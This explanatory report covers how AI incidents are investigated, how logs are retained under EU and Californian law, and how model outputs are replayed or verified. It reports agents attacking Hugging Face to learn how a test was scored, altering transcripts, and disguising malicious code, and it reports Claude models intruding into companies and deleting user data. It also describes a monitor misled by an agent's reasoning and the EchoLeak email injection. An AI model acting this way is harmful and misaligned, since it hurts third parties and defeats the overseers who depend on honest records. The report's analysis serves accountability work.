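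The American foreclosure regulators never asked for this kind of check. It works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so comparing them can reveal gaps in either. But it measures coverage only of agents that used this board, so an agent that took part in the attack without posting there could be missing from both.

Most of the transcripts also had gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost activity when the agent's computing environment was reset. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The changes it noticed were small, but it could not rule out other changes.

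The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, such as in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between:

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here k is the position of the action in the transcript, and k₁ and k₂ are the nearest positions with known times, t₁ and t₂. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 200 and 11:00 at step 300. The formula puts step 250 at 10:30. But if step 210 ran a program for 50 minutes, the correct time would be about 10:55. The investigators tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved and found it accurate in most cases, but they still could not be sure which agent had made one of the discoveries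 first. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have avoided this work.

The most important missing evidence was the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could question it or restart it from a recorded point.

METR therefore had to infer the agents' motives largely from their reasoning text, the same kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is more convincing because many agents gave similar reasons, but copies of one model may share the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. Locking the model away may have been a sensible precaution,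 but it prevented the kind of experiment that had changed Anthropic's explanation.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the OpenAI transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged three million tokens, or a little over two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for each. Nearly 100 people working full-time would need a year to read all 1,300.

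The investigators instead used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, compared with some $16,000 for each finished file in the American foreclosure review. The $300 excludes the investigators' time and the work of OpenAI's staff, and the two reviews were meant to answer very different questions. At $300 each, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion, so Anthropic's second stage was presumably much cheaper and less thorough per transcript.

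The speed of the searches also depended on OpenAI, which raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. At three million tokens per transcript, these would have taken almost 20 hours at the original limit and about two hours at the higher one, a difference that matters on a two-day visit.

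The AI readers made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, but the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader checked the case and suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

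METR was also cautious because GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model could also excuse another copy's behaviour without intending to deceive, because it finds the same reasoning persuasive.

Anthropic found evidence of this weakness in its own monitoring when it tested an existing monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

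Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor caught the problem only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when that text was removed. Running the monitor on each transcript both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

What a search finds also depends on how reviewers phrase the question. METR's early search for deception missed altered records that a more specific search later found. People still have to decide which of the AI readers' findings to trust, and the investigators ran out of time to read much of the output, which came to well over a thousand pages. For three of the 12 searches, they had time to use only a little of the analysis from the final visit.

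### Scope, redaction and payment

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' continued access to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for remediation.

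The investigation did not cover whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. This was the most serious exclusion for a lookback, because the investigation could explain a known incident in detail but could not rule out other victims. OpenAI may have looked for them itself, but METR could not confirm the result.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The agreement guaranteed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers can at least judge these limits.

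METR took no payment apart from the free model credits, so it avoided the foreclosure consultants' financial interest in pleasing the company under review. But it still needs companies to give it access, and an investigator may soften its criticism to protect future access. Some outside laboratories had a similar worry about their relationship with the FBI.

The investigators write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their factual claims and conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI answered questions openly and provided more data when asked.

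The record of the three visits supports them on that last point. The investigators said in their drafts that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI responded by supplying a much better set. This is a good reason to trust the report on the questions the investigators were allowed to examine. But OpenAI chose the boundaries, and a company could set narrow ones to keep the worst evidence out of an otherwise honest investigation.

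Anthropic's agreement with METR for its four incidents appears broader:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Records | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some on request | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

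Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say whether it could redact or block the findings.

METR does not appear to have published those findings by early December 2026. Eight weeks after the announcement was early November, so the parties may have extended the agreement, or METR may still be preparing the report. Until the report is published, the account of why the Claude models acted as they did comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

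METR did publish a different review of Anthropic's work in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers assessed that section without independent access to the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. That same month, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

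The public can check a small part of Anthropic's account. The company released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. The upload also left public traces on PyPI. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, describes how an outsider known as Boyd identified the package the model had uploaded, which Anthropic's July report had not named.

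### What the affected organisations received

The clearest remedy was notifying the affected organisations. Within four days of starting its search, Anthropic had told the two it could reach, and by September it had notified all the affected parties it knew about. Notice after a break-in lets an organisation replace stolen passwords and fix the weakness before someone else uses it. The organisation attacked in January waited about seven months for notice, partly because the July search had missed its case.

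In July Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations to remedy the incidents, but it did not describe the repairs or mention compensation. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data and deleted at least one user's account from the real company's system. The transcript could help the company identify the account and restore it from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of the data. Anthropic also did not say whether its notices reached the users or only the companies that held their information.

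In the PyPI incident, the registry removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms, which were running new packages in isolated environments to check them. If so, most of them probably needed little repair. The exception was the firm whose leaked credentials gave the model access to a live database.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's public disclosure. METR's report does not cover what OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards, because remediation was outside the investigation's scope. It mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal whose computing environment the agents had used without permission, but not whether anyone compensated the customer.

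## Which AI records are kept, and for how long

Anthropic found its January intrusion in August because it had kept the transcript. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, this one would have been gone by the end of July. European law will soon require the logs of many AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but another law there gives injured people ten years or more to sue.

### The European logging rules

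The EU's AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. According to *Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. A benefits agency could therefore arguably comply with a log of times, errors and warnings that contained neither the applicant's words nor the model's answer.

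*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers (the organisations that supply AI systems) to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies the same rule to deployers (the organisations that use the systems on real cases). Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Neither article explains how to choose a longer period, so many organisations will probably keep to the minimum, though a regulator could decide that six months is too short for a system that refuses benefits.

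artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires a provider to keep its technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. A reviewer could therefore use it to learn how two versions differed, but not which of them had handled a particular claim. Article 18 also requires national rules to keep the documentation available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt, but it makes no such provision for logs.

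None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted one in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for jobs, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the six-month and ten-year periods.

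Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to keep logs under the Act. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after the deadline.

The 2026 regulation gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a new power to order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check whether it is complying. This power applies mainly where one company built both the AI system and the model underneath it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. Such an order could stop routine deletion early in an investigation, but it cannot recover what the company has already deleted.

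### Ten years to sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), works on a much longer timescale. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that a correction in May 2026 moved by a day. Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, according to the directive's explanatory text, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

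An injured person has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She also has to sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if her injury was slow to appear. A defect that was slow to appear doesn't extend the ten-year limit. If a system went on sale in 2028 and visibly injured someone that year, but nobody discovered its fault until 2040, she would be too late to sue. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so working out the deadline may require knowing which version caused the harm.

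A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut either presumption.

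The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A log that the company lawfully deleted after six months is no longer at its disposal, so the presumption against companies that withhold evidence might not apply. Like the British car-loan scheme, this could reward a company for keeping fewer records. The presumption for excessive difficulty reduces this incentive, because a missing log makes a claim harder to prove, but the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link was likely. National courts will have to decide how these rules interact.

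The directive would not help most people in the benefits example. It lets individuals, but not businesses, claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI agent erased her family photographs could have a claim. A wrongly refused benefit is a purely financial loss, so the claimant would have to rely on another law unless the refusal also made her ill.

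A company is also not liable if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence suits misalignment unusually well, because the provider of a biased model could argue that the test that exposed the bias did not yet exist. The defence would be harder to use if the provider still controlled the model and could update it when the test appeared. Member states can remove the defence for some products.

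### California's four years

California has a stricter rule for employment decisions. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep records for four years, up from two, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The four years run from the creation of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later.

The record-keeping rule in the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any data used in or produced by an automated system, including data about individual applicants, as well as data used to customise the system for a particular employer. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf also counts as an employer, so outsourcing the screening doesn't avoid the rule.

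The four-year retention period covers the three years that a worker in California generally has to file a discrimination complaint with the state. In Europe, a company may delete its logs after six months but could face a product liability claim more than nine years later.

### What AI companies keep

Providers often delete their own copies even sooner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that, as of May 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

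Some consumer records last longer. In autumn 2025 Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if the user allowed it to train models on them. That year, Google's Gemini app deleted a user's activity after 18 months by default, but kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. The companies kept these records for training and product improvement, and the retention periods did not apply to most business customers, whose systems make decisions about other people.

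The longer retention of flagged content is of limited use for a lookback, because flagged records will seldom include the decisions that a later test shows to be biased. Providers flag content mainly to catch users who break the rules, such as someone asking for help with a weapon. A benefits officer who submits an ordinary application has broken no rule, and a rejection that looks competent contains nothing for a filter to detect.

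Under zero retention, the deployer can still keep its own copy of the records, and a hospital or bank may have good reasons to prefer that arrangement. But the deployer's copy is then the only one, so nobody can compare it with a record held by the provider.

### A fault found after four years

Suppose the benefits agency is in the EU and starts using its model on 1 January 2028. It decides 100,000 claims a year. On 1 January 2032 a researcher shows that the model is biased, and the agency stops both the system and all deletion that same day. If everyone has followed the shortest rule that applies to them, this is what remains of the 400,000 claims:

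| Record | Retention period | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's copy under zero retention | None | Nothing |
| Provider's copy by default | 30 days | About 8,200 claims (2%) |
| Provider's copy of flagged content | Up to two years | Only claims that a filter flagged |
| Logs under the AI Act | Six months | 50,000 claims (12.5%) |
| Decision data under a rule like California's | Four years | All 400,000 claims |
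| Technical documentation | Ten years | System descriptions, but no claims |

If the model wrongly refused 4% of claims throughout, 16,000 people lost money, and the surviving logs cover about 2,000 of them. The agency would probably still have its ordinary case files, so it could list the other applicants and see who was refused. But without the model's inputs and outputs, it could not tell which refusals followed the model's recommendation.

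Any delay in stopping deletion makes this worse. If the flow of cases is steady and the agency stops using the model at once, the share of cases with surviving records is:

share = (R − d) / T

Here R is the retention period, d is the delay before deletion stops, and T is how long the system was in use. With six-month logs and a three-month delay, the share falls to (0.5 − 0.25)/4, or about 6%. With 30-day logs, a one-month delay leaves no records. Even under the four-year rule, the agency would lose the records of about 8,200 claims in the first month.

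The surviving records may also be unrepresentative of earlier years. They all come from the second half of 2031, and the provider may have updated the model several times before then. A random sample of these records would give a good estimate of the error rate for that half-year, but in 2028 the bias could have been stronger or absent.

### What each record can explain

A longer retention period helps only if the records show what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice or understand something, choose well, or carry out an action properly. They use the term "cognitive errors" only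 to classify observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

They then match these causes with the records that could reveal them, under the headings of activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information:

| Record | Causes it can help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Activity logs: user prompts and outside information | Contextual |
| Activity logs: inputs and outputs of the surrounding software | System |
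| Activity logs: reasoning text, responses and actions | All three |
| System documentation: design documents and change logs | System |
| System access: exact version, settings and the model itself | All three, mainly by re-running the incident |
| Tool information: version, permissions, errors and state | Contextual |

In one of their hypothetical examples, a customer service agent looks up a customer's past orders to give tailored advice. Sometimes the order database rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. A reader who saw only the conversation might blame the model, but a record of the tool's error would show the real cause.

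Change logs matter when an update caused the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. The company thought that several changes, each beneficial-looking by itself, might have combined to cause the problem. An investigator could not test that idea without a list of the changes.

In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private information. The public notices explained the attack but not why the assistant complied, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed to distinguish the email's instructions from the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigating the cause would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text. Even then, reasoning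 text can be misleading, as it was in Anthropic's first account of its own incidents.

The framework is designed to explain a known incident, but a lookback also has to find unnoticed cases and the people they affected. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing "anonymized" user identifiers with the logs. If nobody can reverse the anonymisation, the agency could prove that the model wrongly refused a claim but be unable to identify whom to pay. A pseudonym with a separately stored key would protect the applicant's identity in daily use and still let the agency find her.

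One proposal is to keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. That works for a visible accident, but if a model's misalignment is hidden, nobody has a reason to extend the period in time. The same proposal includes a more useful option for this case, which is that companies could keep logs for longer from the beginning when an agent makes financial decisions or has access to people's accounts.

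### The privacy case for deletion

Storage is cheap. Even if each of the 400,000 claims produced three million tokens of text, the archive would take up about five terabytes, which costs around $100 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The serious objection to keeping the archive is privacy.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a specified purpose. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An organisation that wants to keep logs for longer needs its own justification. The possibility of discovering an unknown fault later is a weak justification, because it would justify keeping all data about everyone indefinitely. The GDPR makes allowances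 for data needed in legal claims, but an organisation can argue this need more easily once it expects a dispute.

The law reflects an unfairness in keeping everyone's records. With a 4% error rate, the agency would hold the records of 24 other people for each person it could compensate. Those people would gain nothing, and their applications might describe illnesses, debts or violence at home. An attacker could also break into the archive, as Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company database.

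A court can order a company to keep records it promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would erase the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case.

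OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In November Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, as the victims of a misaligned model would. But a user who deleted a conversation about her health could reasonably object to OpenAI keeping it for a newspaper's copyright claim. The preservation order did not apply to customers with zero-retention agreements. Users who worry that a lawsuit could expose their chats are dependably protected only if the company does not have the data.

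A company can also lose control of its archive by going bankrupt. Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Internet addresses and other user data were also for sale.

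The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the company had promised its users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The initial bidder had offered $10 million through a company formed the day before, and the deal placed no privacy limits on the bidder (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

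People had been unusually open in these chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers from two consumer groups that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". He wanted the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it determined whether the company had the right to collect the data.

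In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This is a large improvement on the original terms, but minors' chats could also help families prove harm. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the chatbots allegedly encouraged sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with minors. Deleting all the minors' chats would protect millions of children from exposure but could also destroy the evidence of harm to some of them.

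### Ways to keep less

One option is to keep the archive separate from the business. California already requires employers to store records of workers' race, sex and national origin separately from the files managers use for personnel decisions. OpenAI put the chats it had to preserve in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. An independent trustee could go further by holding an AI company's records under terms that allowed access only for a lookback. If the trustee owned the archive, the company's creditors would have a much harder time selling it. A court could still order the trustee to hand over records, so legislation would need to support the terms.

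Encryption protects records from thieves and curious employees, but not from a buyer or a court that can obtain the key. Splitting the key among several holders reduces this risk. Suppose the agency, a regulator and a trustee each hold a part, and any two parts open the archive. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of leaking its part, the chance that at least two leak is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

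The same calculation gives the chance of losing the archive if each holder has a 5% chance of losing its part. Requiring all three parts would make leaks rarer, but the agency would lose the archive if any one holder lost its part. The holders' risks also may not be independent, for example if all three use the same security company.

Sampling exposes fewer people. The agency could keep complete records for a random 1% of claims and delete the rest after six months. In the example, the sample would contain 4,000 claims. If 4% of them were wrongly refused, the estimate for the whole population would be 16,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13,600 to 18,400. The sample covers all four years instead of the last six months, but it would identify only about 160 of the people harmed.

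The agency could instead keep a short record of every claim, containing only the claim number, date, model version, recommendation and final decision. These records would reveal little about applicants' lives, but would let the agency list everyone whose refusal followed the model's advice. That would be enough to give them all the same remedy, such as a fresh decision. The records would not show whose informal writing had triggered the bias, because nobody knew in 2028 that writing style would matter. The agency could combine the two methods, using the sample to find and measure the fault and the short records to contact people. Applicants would then have to supply their documents again, and some would no longer have them.

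California requires employers to collect the race, sex and national origin of job applicants, but lets them keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms. The summaries could show that a screening tool had rejected far more women than men, but not which applicants were women.

European law makes a compromise harder for the most sensitive data. The 2026 regulation lets companies and agencies use information such as ethnicity or health to detect bias if no other data would work. They may not share this information with other parties, which seems to rule out an independent trustee or reviewer. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. If fixing the model counts as correcting the bias, an agency would have to delete the data while still needing it to find the people the old model had harmed.

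## Re-running an AI decision years later

If the benefits agency has kept its records and somebody still has the model, the agency can run an old claim again. It can do this in three ways, each useful for answering a different question.

A replay runs the same system version on the same recorded inputs to reproduce what it did. The agency can use it to check that a stored answer is genuine, or to recover one that nobody stored. Resampling means running the model many times to measure how often it does something. Anthropic used it to test why its models had broken into real companies. In a re-decision, the agency ignores the old model and has someone decide the claim again under the rules that applied at the time.

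Only a re-decision can show that a refusal was wrong. A perfect replay of a wrongful refusal is the same wrongful refusal, and resampling shows only how reliably the model repeats it. The three methods also need different records:

| | Replay | Resampling | Re-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and exact version | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and surrounding code | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
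| Sampling settings | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Random seed | Needed if the model chooses partly by chance | New seeds for each run | Not needed |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Needed | Needed up to the restart point | Original documents only |
| Same chips and serving software | Needed for an exact match | Helpful | Not needed |
| Eligibility rules in force at the time | Only if the model saw them | Only if the model saw them | Needed |

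The software that runs a model is easy to overlook when re-running its decisions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely token. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Anyone who later re-ran those requests on the same weights but with the repaired software would get better answers than the users had received, and might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

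Resampling can measure how a bias affected a single claim. Suppose the agency runs a refused claim 1,000 times as the applicant wrote it, and the model recommends refusal 700 times. The agency then rewrites the claim in formal English, changing nothing else, and the model recommends refusal 400 times. At most 400 of the 700 refusals would have happened anyway, so the informal wording made the difference in at least 300 of them, or 43%. It could have made the difference in as many as 600, because the model recommended approval for the formal version 600 times. The chance that this applicant was refused because of her writing style is therefore between 43% and 86%. More runs would not narrow that range, so the agency could not say whether the bias was more likely than not the cause.

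The method is more useful for deciding which claims to review first. If 100,000 of the agency's 400,000 claims were refused, running each refused claim 100 times in each version would take 20 million runs and cost $200,000, assuming one cent per run. Caseworkers could then start with the claims where the wording made the most difference.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the highest-scoring token, the same input often produces different outputs on different runs.

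The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the exact answer is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for every token.

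Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of additions changes mainly because a server processes many people's requests together in a batch and divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. A claimant's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was at the time. A common explanation had been that a chip's many parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

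The researchers asked the language model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". These two continuations had nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one scored higher, and the model then generated the rest of the answer from different text.

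They then replaced the parts of the software that added numbers differently depending on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The repair made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the repair, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

When a replay produces different wording, it sometimes also produces a different decision. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. The rate for benefit claims could be different, but if the same share of the agency's recommendations depended on server load, 10,000 claims would be affected. A replay that approved one of those claims would not prove that the stored refusal was forged. In a comparison across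 many claims, the effect should mostly cancel out, because server load is unrelated to how an applicant writes.

### The price of exact repetition

The overhead of repeatable serving has fallen considerably since the 2025 experiment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the repair to SGLang, a widely used serving program, within weeks. *CoRun* (2026) found that the repair could still cut the amount of work a busy server could do by up to 74%, and proposes controlling how the server schedules requests instead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard software but makes every batch the same size and layout.

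Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already give the same result whatever the batch. Results still vary because the server picks a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their system finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, while the repeatable modes built into two popular programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The smaller slowdown is a weak reason for refusing to make important decisions repeatable.

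An exact replay years later is harder. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only while the model, the software build, the type of chip and the number of chips stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* shows that splitting a model across a different number of chips can change its answers. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the memory of earlier text must also behave consistently, because even repeatable arithmetic can produce a different output if the software gives it a different input. To replay a 2028 decision exactly in 2032, the agency would need the software and the type of chip it used in 2028.

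It would also need to have used repeatable serving in 2028. If it switches only when the investigation starts, the new runs will match each other but not necessarily the original.

### Checking a stored answer without reproducing it

An investigator can often check a stored answer without replaying the decision exactly. Karvonen and colleagues feed the answer back through the model and check each token given the stored text before it, so an early difference does not carry over into later checks. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

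The method uses the random seed, the number that determines the model's chance choices. Common serving software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. A checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so she should nearly always pick the same token. When she does not, she measures the gap:

gap = (sᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (s꜀ + T × g꜀)

Here s is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The subscript v refers to the token that the checker's model picks, and c refers to the token in the record. Suppose T is 1 and the record contains "refuse", with a score of 4.10 and a random number of 0.50, but the checker's model picks "approve", with a score of 4.05 and a random number of 0.57. The gap is (4.05 + 0.57) − (4.10 + 0.50) = 0.02, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would suggest a different model, different settings or an altered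 record.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. But if each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a model writing 300 tokens by itself would reproduce the whole answer only about 0.2% of the time. The token-by-token check, though, needed no more than 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when a provider had substituted a cheaper copy of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits each.

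If a record lacks a version number but the provider kept several versions of the model, an investigator could test which one best fits the stored answers. A one-word recommendation contains too little evidence to identify the version, so she would have to pool many claims from the same period.

Small changes are harder to detect. When one of the three models tested ran on a mixture of chip types, the standard version of the check could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1. Without the seed, an investigator can still check how likely the model was to produce each token, but detecting some faults takes 5 to 10 times as much text. A dishonest provider can also fool this simpler check by adjusting the temperature.

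Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but take much more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for models with up to 70 billion weights, but they cover a standardised version of the calculation. Such a proof, if produced years later, shows that the model gives this output under the standard procedure, but not that the original run happened. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model before serving anyone and record the scores behind each choice as it goes. An auditor can later check whether those scores fit that model within a tolerance.

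### When the model is gone

None of these checks works without the weights, and access to most commercial models ends within a few years. OpenAI will shut down its November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 in April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. Customers will also lose access then to versions they have trained further on their own data. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before public models are retired. In the benefits example, the researcher finds the bias after four years, by which time access to the model could have ended.

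A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, then tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. In September 2025 it had offered graduates of elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. In the repeat test, the gap was about €13,000, and a preference for founders with French names had disappeared. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain, though no single change was conclusive under the strictest test.

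Facchini could not find out why. OpenAI might have changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself. Although Facchini was a careful researcher studying exactly this problem, the 2025 records did not include the model name that the server returned with each answer. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the best evidence of which model had answered was the code that sent the requests.

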